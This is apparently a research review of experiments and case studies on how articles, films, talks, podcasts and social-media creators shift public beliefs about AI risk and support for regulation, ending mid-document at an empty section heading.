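In May 2024, American researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 people to read a roughly 400-word mock news article on AI's benefits, a matching one on its harms, or only a one-sentence definition of AI. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. The harms article warned, for example, that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

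On a seven-point scale, the harms article made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative, while the benefits article made them 0.40 points more positive. Readers of the harms article also rated the importance of federal AI regulation 0.21 points higher than people who had read only the definition. The benefits article had no detectable effect on that rating.

These estimates may be somewhat too large. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they had no equivalent way to remove impatient people from the control group, which read no article. That left 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out equal in size, the remaining article readers were more patient than the control group, and the groups were no longer fully random.

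Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, also found that beliefs moved more than policy views, on the narrower subject of AI's environmental impact. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, to read that it uses a great deal, or to read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5. The positive text improved people's view of AI's effect by 21 points and lowered support for regulation by 4, though the drop in support could be due to chance.

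The two negative messages moved beliefs by 13% and 15% of the full length of the scale, but each moved support for regulation by about 3%. One likely reason is that many people already wanted regulation. In the environmental experiment, participants who read no message averaged 42 on the regulation question, well above the neutral point of zero. Another is that a reader can accept that AI uses a lot of electricity and still doubt that the government would regulate it well.

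Brodeur and colleagues also varied whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, and it made almost no difference. But the participants had no history with either messenger, whereas Steven Bartlett's listeners have spent many hours with him, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a trusted host is worth paying.

Shorter messages have had smaller effects. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an earlier experiment in which Americans read a single sentence presenting AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. Those who read the social progress version were more supportive of AI, but the gap in support for developing it was only about 4 percentage points. Adding pictures, including some of menacing film robots, had no effect.

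### Films and podcasts are almost untested

There appears to be no published controlled test of *The AI Doc* or of any of the podcast interviews with Hinton, Yampolskiy and others. New York University's School of Professional Studies has published viewers' reflections on the film, but these are closer to reviews. One viewer wrote that the film made them think about their own role in shaping AI. Another complained that the many chief executives in it made parts feel like a sales pitch. Nobody measured these viewers' opinions beforehand or compared them with similar people who hadn't seen the film.

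*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a randomised trial registered in June 2026, assigns participants to one of three video conditions and measures their support for AI-specific regulation, among other things. It also measures behaviour, by recording whether they opt in to learning new skills. Most of its other measures concern jobs, incomes and wealth, so it will probably reveal more about economic fears than about fears of extinction. The trial is under way or recently finished, and no results seem to be public yet.

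Video may not work better than text, even though it is more vivid. In *Let's Get Reel* (2026), international relations researchers compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with pictures and a short text. They expected the video to produce the strongest emotional response, but it did not. However, a video generated for an experiment is a poor substitute for a good documentary, and the study was not about AI risk.

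### An evening at Harvard

The closest thing to a test of a long programme was an event in a lecture hall on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke to about 180 people for 13 minutes, summarising the book's case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the last 13 minutes went to the audience.

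In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared audience members' answers to an anonymous survey just before and just after a public event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven probability ranges, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range.

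Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers could be matched, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but only because the middle answer moved up by one range. Most people (61%) did not change their answer.

Newcomers moved most, as these figures from Kestin and Soares show.

| How much people said they already knew | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
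|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour on another subject. Some would probably have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked twice. Others may have felt awkward giving a low number after hearing such a worried speaker, as the researchers acknowledge. Other AI news is unlikely to explain the changes, because little of it could have reached people while they sat in the hall.

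Kestin and Soares report odds of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. They compared the hypothesis that people were equally likely to move up or down with whichever rate of upward movement best fits the answers. This method can never favour the first hypothesis, and even very high odds don't establish that the arguments caused the shift.

The audience was also far from typical. People who attend a talk with that title already think about the subject, and their average estimate before Soares spoke was 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%. Part of this difference may arise because the audience, unlike the researchers, was told to assume that companies are unimpeded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic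 Risks* reports his objection that questions worded this way promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Such wording could inflate the Harvard estimates, but it can't easily explain the rise, because the audience saw the same wording both times.

Self-selection could bias the result in either direction, because a sympathetic audience may be easier to persuade but also has less room to change its views. The missing answers are a clearer problem, since forty people completed only the first survey and some of them may have left unimpressed. If the 91 attendees outside the matched group did not change their minds, the average rise across the whole audience was about 3 points, half the published figure.

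The pattern by familiarity also deserves some caution. The researchers waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand. Someone who found the talk eye-opening may have decided that she had known only "a little", so being persuaded may have affected which category she chose, rather than the reverse. The result for experts rests on ten people. Even if experts were as likely to move up as those who knew "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. Experts may well have objections ready, though. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) collected some from AI experts, one of whom wrote that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all".

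Both people who wrote the Harvard study were on the stage, and one of them, Soares, was promoting the argument that the survey tested, so he had particular reason to hope for a rise. They also chose the questions, decided how to analyse the answers and interpreted the result. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and they list most of the limitations above. But the finding would be much stronger if an outside team found the same rise in the audience and not in a comparison group, perhaps people at a science lecture on another subject the same week.

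### Earlier tests in America and the Netherlands

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, ran a similar exercise online some years ago with 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Each group answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger of AI. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, almost the same increase in percentage points as at Harvard but from a much lower starting point.

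The Observatory also asked participants which events could cause human extinction, and counted its message as effective for anyone who ranked AI higher afterwards or named it for the first time. By this measure, awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the item. But the measure counts every rise as a success and treats a fall as no change, so even random answers both times would have produced a good number of successes. The change in the average estimate is more informative because falls can cancel out rises.

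Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, but the videos and articles had different content, so format alone may not explain the difference. Readers of the summary offered other explanations. One noticed that longer items seemed to do better, and another singled out a CNN clip featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking. A third thought the clip did well because of another speaker in it, the author James Barrat.

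Like the Harvard study, these tests had no control group. Another reader pointed out that people on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, tend to be liberal and highly educated. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific but balanced their samples by ideology and gender.

### Do people just repeat what they have read?

People who have just read that AI may kill everyone might repeat this claim in a survey out of politeness, or because it is fresh in their minds, without believing it any more than before.

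In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people, 20 of them his own friends and family, a short text on AI risk and then asked whether reading it had affected their concern. They could answer that they were less concerned, that nothing had changed, or that they were more concerned, to one of three degrees. He reported that 79% were more concerned and 81% more supportive of federal regulation, and took this as confirmation that public opinion is easy to influence. But the question told participants what the text was for, three of the five possible answers were "more concerned", and Wilson didn't record their views beforehand. The result therefore mainly measures how people rate a text when its author is asking.

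AI Impacts, a group that surveys researchers about the future of AI, ran a more revealing test. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll that asked Americans for the probability that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or disempowerment, before and after they read one of eleven arguments. One argument was a dummy. The pollsters introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

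The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 points. About 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the rest didn't change them. The dummy argument, a paragraph about music, ranked ninth of the eleven at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. This suggests that many people were responding to the label or answering carelessly, and small shifts in other surveys may contain much of the same noise.

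An early round of the poll listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates of the risk and 7 raised them. Perhaps they weighed both sides and found the counterarguments stronger, or perhaps they followed whatever they had read last. The argument from expert opinion fits the second explanation better. It was the least effective at raising estimates, and it cited expert probabilities of extinction such as 5%. Participants had started with an average of 24%, so a reader suggested that they had just lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure.

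AI Impacts calls its poll small and scrappy, and the results depended on how people entered their answers. Participants who chose from buttons for ranges such as 1–5% gave much lower initial estimates than those who typed a number or moved a slider. This is a reason not to treat anyone's stated probability of extinction as a firm belief.

One way researchers can guard against participants simply repeating what they have just read is to give the comparison group a dummy message that looks as relevant as the real one. Hoes and Gilardi gave their comparison group nothing to read. This controls for the passing of time and for being surveyed, but not for the hint that a message gives about the purpose of the study.

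Another way to test whether people are just repeating the message is to ask about things it did not mention. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, people who read about AI's energy use also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points. The text didn't mention that effect, so some of the change went beyond repetition. But the shift was only about a third as large as the one on the environment, where the question came closest to restating the message.

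Researchers can also ask participants to act, since signing something takes a little more effort than ticking "more concerned". Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their early measures, although their main test of distraction relied on ratings. Finally, researchers can ask again later. Every result in this section comes from answers given straight after the message. People who were only being polite should return to their old answers within days, though people who were sincerely but briefly persuaded may do so too.

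### Which change each study measured

The table shows the four changes separately. Percentages with a plus sign are shifts as a share of the scale's full length, and a dash means the study's main results don't include that measure.

| Study | Comparison group | Belief about what AI will do | Concern | Support for regulation | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, existential headlines | Yes | +6% to +7% | – | – | – |
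| Mock articles of May 2024, harms version | Yes | +13% | – | +3.5% | – |
| Brodeur and colleagues, negative text | Yes | +15% | – | +3% | – |
| AI Impacts, real arguments | One dummy argument | +1% | – | – | – |
| Kestin and Soares | No | +6% | – | – | Agreement rose from 93% to 96% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | No | +7% | – | – | – |
| Wilson | No | – | 79% said it rose | 81% said it rose | – |

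The concern column is almost empty, although researchers often use the word. Hoes and Gilardi write that headlines about existential risk increased "concerns", but they asked people how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are and how serious they would be. A person can give higher ratings on all three questions without feeling more worried.

The entry for priority is weaker evidence than it looks. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and people can agree to that without ranking it above any other issue. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, but three years later Jain reported that only 6% put AI in their top two issues. To measure salience, researchers would have to ask people to rank AI against housing, health care and other issues,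 either before and after a message or in randomly assigned groups. None of these studies published such a result.

In October 2025, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI, four at a time from a set of 18, and had them pick the most and least compelling in each batch. Messages about jobs ranked highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. The Seismic Foundation's advice to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction is based on this work.

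The test only ranked the messages against each other, so it can't establish the researchers' conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. One message has to rank last even if all 18 would persuade people, and the top message might persuade nobody. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction did change beliefs slightly. Nobody in the test signed a petition or wrote to a legislator, and the focus groups mentioned by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that even concern about the top-ranked theme may not lead to political action. People cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI, but they rarely connected the danger with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

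## How long the effects last and whether viewers act

A campaigner needs some of a message's effect to last until a bill comes up, and some of the audience to act. Studies of films about nuclear war and climate change are a better guide to both than the experiments on AI, because several researchers went back to viewers weeks or months later, and one counted purchases instead of asking people what they planned to do.

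### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that the film drew 62% of the television audience at that hour. Controversy helped draw them in. Powell's University of Chicago thesis notes that the National Education Association, a teachers' union, issued its first parent advisory, urging parents not to let children watch unattended.

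Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient to people. They thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a war. But they were more likely to say they would take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

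Intentions rose while efficacy fell, which is odd if efficacy helps turn belief into action. Perhaps people felt they ought to do something even if it was useless. Or perhaps making a promise to a survey interviewer takes so little effort that efficacy hardly matters.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups to see whether people acted after *The Day After* aired. They concluded that the film did not set off a new crusade against nuclear weapons. Their random national telephone surveys, conducted before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast, found that it did not transform views of defence or nuclear war. The one surprise was a rally-round-the-flag effect that helped President Reagan, although many had expected the film to turn the public against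 the arms race.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Schofield and Pavelchak asked about feelings, expectations and salience, while the opinion polls that reported little change asked mainly about government policy. In the text experiments on AI, beliefs also changed more than support for regulation.

Schofield and Pavelchak found that many of the changes in viewers also appeared in people who had not watched the film, and attributed this to the publicity around it. This makes the film's own effect hard to determine, because comparing viewers with non-viewers would miss any effect the publicity had on both groups.

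Survey data in Powell's thesis show that the expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when *The Day After* appeared, so the film did not start the fear. It may have slowed the decline, but nobody knows what would have happened without it. The film had 100 million viewers but did not start a movement. Physicians for Social Responsibility, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, nevertheless claimed in *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) that it had a major role in shaping American opinion.

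### An Inconvenient Truth

*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is a documentary built around a lecture on climate change by Al Gore, the former American vice-president. The share of Americans who blamed global warming on human activity rose from 41% to 50% in the months after its release, according to a Pew survey cited in The Conversation's *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark*. It is hard to know whether the film contributed to this rise, a problem also raised in the article.

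The film took about $20 million in American cinemas in June and July 2006. If tickets cost $6.50 on average, about 3 million people saw it in those two months, or 1% of the population. Even if all of them had changed their minds, they could directly account for only about 1 of the 9 points. News coverage and conversations about the film might explain some of the rest, as might events unrelated to Gore.

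Studies of people who did see the film found clearer changes. In *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, Nolan (2010) ran two studies, one of cinemagoers and one of students. Watching the film increased people's knowledge of the causes of global warming, their concern about it and their willingness to cut their own emissions. But in the second study, that willingness did not necessarily turn into action a month later.

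Who delivers the message may matter a little. In December 2008, researchers showed 274 American students one of four versions of a three-and-a-half-minute clip from the film. All four used the same words, delivered by Gore in a lecture, by an actor playing a climate scientist in either a lecture hall or an interview, or by an unseen narrator over graphics. Students who saw Gore scored 0.8 points higher than those who heard the unseen narrator on a seven-point scale of how inclined they were to discuss the subject with others, and part of the difference was associated with stronger feelings such as fear and anger. The versions did not differ reliably in how much they made students want to look for more information or persuade their friends. Every student saw some version of the clip, and the researchers didn't check what students did afterward, so the experiment can't show that the film itself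 makes people act.

Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, studied sales of carbon offsets instead of self-reports. Offsets are payments to projects that cut emissions, such as tree planting, to make up for the buyer's own emissions. He obtained records of 12,902 offsets sold by the non-profit Carbonfund between March 2006 and March 2008, and a list of the 1,389 American postcodes with a cinema that showed the film. He then compared changes in sales within 10 miles of those postcodes with changes further away.

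In the first two months after the film's release, sales in the nearer areas rose by about 50% relative to those further away. The main estimates ranged from 45% to 63%, depending on the statistical model, and the increase appeared to be larger within five miles of a showing than between five and ten. At other times, sales in the two sets of areas followed similar trends. This is unusually good evidence that a film caused people to act, because any other cause would have to have affected the areas near the cinemas only while the film was showing.

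In absolute terms the effect was tiny. Jacobsen calculated that the film led to 182 extra offset purchases from Carbonfund, worth $16,150. Carbonfund had at most 2.5% of the market, so he scaled up to all sellers and estimated roughly 7,280 extra purchases nationally. The film sold 3 million tickets, so that is about one purchase for every 420 people who saw it. Most purchases presumably took a few minutes and a credit card, so they were not much harder than writing to a legislator.

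The extra sales did not last. Jacobsen found weaker signs of an effect in August and September, and almost none by October. The film was leaving cinemas over the same period, and its monthly takings fell from $12 million in June to $1 million in September. The drop in sales may therefore reflect far fewer new viewers rather than a loss of interest among people who had already seen the film.

Carbonfund typically sold offsets for a year at a time, so whether buyers renewed them a year later was a better test of whether viewers stayed committed. Jacobsen found no sign of a second rise in June and July 2007. But Carbonfund had not sent buyers a specific reminder, and some may have forgotten. Renewals by only some of the buyers would also have been hard to detect. Carbonfund's sales near the cinemas averaged about 450 a month over the whole period, so if half of the 182 extra buyers had renewed,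 they would have added only about 10% to a typical month's sales.

### The Age of Stupid

*The Age of Stupid* (2009) is a British film in which an old man in a ruined world of 2055 watches footage from 2008 and asks why nobody acted. Its makers wanted to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists. In *Lights, camera … action?*, Howell (2011) recruited 241 people in the foyer of an Edinburgh cinema during the opening days and gave them questionnaires just before and just after the film. She surveyed 162 of them again after 10 to 14 weeks. *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications* (Howell, 2014) adds a fourth questionnaire, about 15 months after the film, and 104 people completed all four.

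This table shows the percentage of those 104 who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Before | Just after | 10–14 weeks | 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I feel motivated to try to do something about climate change | 94.0 | 95.1 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| I can do something to stop it getting worse | 89.2 | 94.1 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| I do as much as I can about it | 66.0 | 52.0 | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| It's worth lobbying politicians about it | 89.1 | 88.3 | 83.7 | 79.9 |

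People left the cinema feeling more able to do something and guiltier about how little they were already doing. Both feelings had faded by the first follow-up. Belief in lobbying fell below its starting level and stayed there. Howell attributes the drop to a scandal over the expenses of British members of parliament, which broke between the screenings and the first follow-up. That is plausible, but the scandal could also have hidden a lasting effect of the film, which a comparison group would have helped to detect.

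The film had little room to increase viewers' concern or activism in any case, and Howell described it as largely "preaching to the converted". Before seeing it, 82% of the original 241 respondents were already very concerned about climate change, 62% had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned on it, and 36% were actively involved in one.

At the first follow-up, 20 of the 162 people who replied said they had sent a message to a politician because of the film, and 7 said it had got them involved, or more involved, in a campaigning group. Even if none of the people who dropped out wrote to a politician, 8% of the original 241 did, which is a high rate. However, many in this audience were already used to writing to politicians, as another 34% of those who replied had done so in the past year for other reasons.

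The 8% also depends on viewers knowing why they acted, and Howell's last questionnaire gives good reason to doubt this. More people credited the film with their habits than had done so a year earlier. For many of the habits, at least half of those who credited the film had previously said they were doing the same thing for another reason. Some may have done more later, perhaps because her questions prompted them, but it is hard to believe that the film led people who already composted to start composting more several months after seeing it.

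Howell also checked one set of promises against what people later said they had done. Twenty of the people who stayed to the end had said that, because of the film, they would holiday without flying that year. Nine of them flew, compared with the ten she would have expected if their intentions had made no difference. People who had planned not to fly for other reasons were much more likely to keep to it, perhaps because their commitment was older or they had less money.

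The film gave viewers little help with political action. Many early screenings provided a leaflet of suggestions, but neither the film nor the leaflet explained how to lobby a politician. When Howell asked viewers to describe in their own words the message they were taking away, only 9% mentioned lobbying. Weeks later, 72% said they would like to do more to raise awareness or lobby, and 71% of those said a lack of time was what stopped them.

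### How fast persuasion fades

A convenient way to describe fading is a half-life, the time it takes for an effect to fall to half its size:

**effect remaining = initial effect × ½^(time elapsed ÷ half-life)**

With a half-life of four weeks, an 8-point rise in concern would shrink to 4 points after four weeks, 2 after eight and 1 after twelve. To estimate a half-life, researchers have to question the same people at least twice after the message, once straight away and once later.

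Among Howell's viewers, agreement with "I do as much as I can" fell by 14 points during the film, from 66% to 52%, and about 12 weeks later it was still 5.8 points below its starting level. The effect therefore had a half-life of about nine and a half weeks. At that rate, only 0.1 points should have remained after 15 months. The actual figure was 1.5 points, a difference of one or two people in a group of about 100.

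The fit is encouraging, but the estimate is fragile because it rests on a handful of people changing their answers, has no comparison group, and applies to only one of the statements. The rise in "I can do something" had vanished by the first follow-up, so its half-life was shorter, but how much shorter is unknown because Howell did not question people in between. The formula also assumes that effects fade at a constant rate to zero. They might instead drop sharply in the first few days and then level off, leaving a small change that lasts for years. Two follow-ups in a group this small can't rule that out.

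If the 6.4-point rise at the Harvard event had the same half-life of nine and a half weeks, about 2.5 points would remain after three months and almost nothing after a year. A campaign would then do better to schedule its screening shortly before a vote.

### Following the same people for months

One film on one evening is also a poor model of how people now hear about AI. Someone who heard every episode of Steven Bartlett's podcast in 2025 heard five long interviews featuring warnings about AI between June and December. With a half-life of nine and a half weeks, the June interview would have kept about 15% of its effect by the last one, and the September interview about a third. The three most recent would have kept most of theirs, and the combined effect would be about three times that of a single interview. But this assumes that the fifth interview moves a listener as much as the first,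 which is doubtful if the guests repeat one another.

Familiarity with the host may matter as much as repetition. Regular viewers often come to feel that they know a host who does not know them, which researchers call a parasocial relationship. They may therefore accept claims from the host that they would question from a stranger, and keep watching when the conversation turns to a subject they would otherwise skip.

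The best test of these ideas took place during the 2024 American election. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. They randomly assigned some participants to follow five left-leaning creators from August to December. One group followed creators who mostly discussed politics. Another followed creators who mostly posted about subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally raised a policy issue. A third group followed creators who almost never mentioned politics, a fourth received emails and texts summarising the policy messages, and a fifth received nothing.

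Recommending a creator is not enough to make people watch, so some participants could also earn money for following the creators recommended to them. The largest incentive was a set of nine quizzes, one every two weeks, which paid $20 for correct answers about the creators' non-political posts. The main results come from the quiz groups, whose members watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator, or 55 to 75 in all.

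Following either kind of political creator moved people's policy views about 0.1 standard deviations to the left compared with following non-political creators. That would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile. Part of the gap comes from the non-political group moving to the right. Chmel and colleagues think this happened because the quizzes led people to spend about 10% more time on social media when right-wing content was doing well there. A campaign that gets people to watch more videos about AI may also expose them to more of whatever else the app recommends.

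The differences in policy views were largest just before the election and weaker in January. Many participants kept watching the creators after the payments stopped, so this decline doesn't reliably show how quickly the effects fade once viewing ends. An effect on participants' choice of causes to donate to did last until January. Those who had followed the political or occasionally political creators favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points more than the comparison groups did.

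Months of watching these creators had no detectable effect on political participation, including voter registration, turnout, protests and various other activities. The researchers point out that turnout in 2024 was already very high, so there were fewer non-voters to mobilise. That may explain the result for voting, but it can't explain the result for protests, which most people never attend.

The creators who seldom discussed politics are the closest match for a presenter like Hank Green or Bartlett. They changed policy views about as much as the political creators did, with far fewer political videos, so each of those videos probably had a larger effect. Participants also rated them as more informative and trustworthy. This is a reason for AI campaigners to pay for a few minutes on a popular science or cookery channel rather than start another channel about AI.

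The evidence that trust caused the difference is weaker. Effects were largest among people who felt most connected to their creators, but the researchers did not assign that feeling at random. Someone who agreed with a creator's politics from the start might both like the creator more and be easier to persuade. The group that received emails and texts generally changed less than those who followed creators. This fits the idea that a familiar person is more persuasive, but the difference could also be because reading an email takes less attention than watching dozens of videos.

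Chmel and colleagues suggest that their estimates may understate the effect, since people who choose a creator should form a stronger bond than people paid to watch. The partisan news experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt this, because the news most affected people who would rather have watched something else. Podcast fans may trust the host more than other listeners do but have less left to learn from him.

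### How far this applies to AI

After *An Inconvenient Truth*, viewers worried about climate change could buy an offset, change a light bulb or drive less, and feel that they had made a start. A viewer who fears losing control of AI has no obvious equivalent at home, so almost everything useful they can do is political. *The Day After* is the closer precedent in this respect, and it produced intentions without a movement. Jacobsen's evidence of real behaviour concerned a private purchase, so his 50% figure is not a sound basis for forecasting letters to Congress.

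Audiences also start with different opinions, which may make AI audiences easier to move. Howell's viewers were already so concerned that a film could hardly worry them more, whereas at the Harvard event the people who said they knew least about AI risk moved most. Behaviour may follow a similar pattern. Of the 11 viewers in Howell's study who were doing least about climate change for reasons other than the film, 5 credited the film with many new actions, compared with none of the 19 who were doing most. These numbers are very small and rely on the same self-reports that proved unreliable a year later.

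A frightening film may also affect newcomers in opposite ways. In *Fear Appeals and the Formation of Active Publics*, Roser and Thompson (1995) showed a film about environmental contamination to 102 students who had not been involved with the issue. The students' thoughts and feelings while watching were related to whether they preferred to resist the message, find out more or take action. If a film about extinction makes half its new viewers write letters and the other half avoid the subject, an average across all of them could hide both reactions.

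In 1983 one broadcast could dominate conversation for a week and reach people who never watched it. Audiences are now spread across far more presenters. The Ash Center's *Building Capacity to Use Social Media* (2026) cites a count of 1.5 million full-time content creators in 2024, seven and a half times as many as in 2020. A film about AI is therefore less likely to become something everybody hears about. But a recommendation system can follow it with more videos on the same subject, which could make its effects fade more slowly among people who keep clicking.

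Continuing news coverage of AI also makes it hard to measure how long a film's effects last. Someone who saw *The AI Doc* in March 2026 could have read in July that software agents had attacked Hugging Face. If that viewer was still worried in August, the film, the attack or both could be responsible. A field experiment could separate the film's effect from that of the news if researchers surveyed people who were invited to see the film and people who weren't, three and six months later, and gave everyone the same chance to write to a legislator.

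## How sharing and conversation extend an audience

After *The Day After* aired, Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who had watched it and people who had not. AI-risk media could also affect people who never see them. The nurse with the cooking clips might send her brother a link to the video, or she might describe it to him over dinner. If she describes it, he could become more worried about AI without being counted as a viewer.

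In what sociologists call two-step flow, ideas pass from the media to people who follow a subject closely, and from them to friends, relatives and colleagues who don't. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues proposed it after interviewing voters in an Ohio county during the 1940 presidential election. The voters mentioned political conversations more often than radio or print. The researchers called the attentive people opinion leaders, though most were not prominent. One might be a factory worker whose workmates asked him what he thought of the candidates.

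If ideas about AI spread this way, an audience that already agrees with a film may still be worth reaching. Howell's Edinburgh cinemagoers were already very worried about climate change, but they could have gone home and talked to people who were less worried. But campaigners lose control of the message when viewers pass it on, because the brother hears only what the nurse remembers and thinks worth repeating.

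### People who only talked to viewers

In *No Need to Watch*, Druckman, Levendusky and McLain (2017) tested the second step in a laboratory. Some participants watched partisan television news, while others only talked with people who had. The discussions spread the programme's message to people who had not seen it, and could even amplify it. The effect depended on whether a group contained supporters of one party or a mixture. Like the publicity around *The Day After*, such conversations would make a film's effect look smaller in a comparison of viewers with non-viewers.

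The experiment guaranteed a conversation. Outside the laboratory, a viewer has to bring up AI and the other person has to be willing to discuss it. Druckman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know to what extent the process occurs in ordinary life.

### News stories timed by a coin toss

Researchers who want to study public conversation in ordinary life have a problem, because a post on social media can reach anybody in the country. They can't show an article to half of all Americans and keep the other half from hearing about it. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, got round this by randomly choosing weeks instead of people. Each experiment had five steps:

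1. The researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs.
2. Between two and five news outlets volunteered to work together. They agreed on a narrower subject within that area, and each normally wrote one article.
3. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news about the policy area. They would not have picked a fortnight in which the president was due to give a speech on immigration, for example.
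4. They tossed a coin to decide in which of the two weeks the outlets would publish, usually on the Tuesday. In the other week the outlets tried not to publish more than usual on the subject.
5. The researchers counted posts on Twitter about the policy area over six days and compared the two weeks.

They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. Editors normally run a story when they expect people to be interested in it, so without the coin toss, nobody could tell whether the articles had started the conversation or followed it.

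On the first day, the articles increased posts in the policy area by 19.4%, or about 4,400 posts. The effect then shrank and was close to zero by the sixth day. Over the six days, the articles added 13,166 posts, a 10.4% increase over the ordinary number for that period. King and colleagues report a 62.7% increase because they compare the six-day total with the ordinary number of posts on one average day.

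On the first day, about 3,300 more people than usual posted about the policy area, so the rise in posts did not come only from a few enthusiasts posting repeatedly. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and across regions.

Posts on the exact subject of the articles rose much more sharply, by 454% on the first day and 123% on the sixth. But few people had been discussing those subjects before, so the rise came to only about 570 posts, or 4% of all the extra posts. Nearly all the extra posts were about the wider policy area. If conversation about AI follows the same pattern, a video about extinction might mostly lead people to talk about AI and jobs, or about their frustrations with a chatbot.

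The articles also brought in 26,720 extra page views on the subject. If everyone who posted had first read an article, that would mean about one post for every two page views, which is hard to believe. The count does miss some readers, because some outlets did not share their page-view data and some people would have seen the stories in print. Even so, many people were probably responding to other people's posts, as two-step flow would predict. King and colleagues suggest this may have happened but did not trace who replied to whom.

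The size of the effect is very uncertain. Because each experiment was so expensive, the researchers had planned to stop once they had a statistically significant result. They roughly estimate that the plausible range is from about zero to twice the estimate. They also chose quiet weeks, and most of the outlets were small, many of them on the left, such as The Nation and The Progressive. AI has had few quiet weeks in 2026, so a new film about it has to compete with far more news. A large outlet might start more conversation. King and colleagues found that discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% in a day after a New York Times story about fracking and drinking water, but they had not chosen the date at random.

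### Talking more without changing one's mind

The extra posts came from both supporters and opponents of the views in the articles. Posts from supporters increased slightly more, which moved the overall balance of opinion on Twitter about 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' side. This could have happened without anyone changing their mind, if people who already agreed became more willing to post.

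Later experiments offer some evidence that news can inform people without persuading them. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, on stories about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equality. In four experiments with about 15,000 people, they compared the effects of true and invented stories. They found large differences in readers' factual beliefs but almost none in their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term.

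They also presented some of the stories as sponsored content, which anyone can pay a news site to carry. The effect on factual knowledge was only modestly smaller than when the same material ran as ordinary news. This is encouraging for groups such as ControlAI that pay to reach other people's audiences if they mainly want to teach facts, but much less so if they expect the facts to change what people want the government to do.

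### What people choose to pass on

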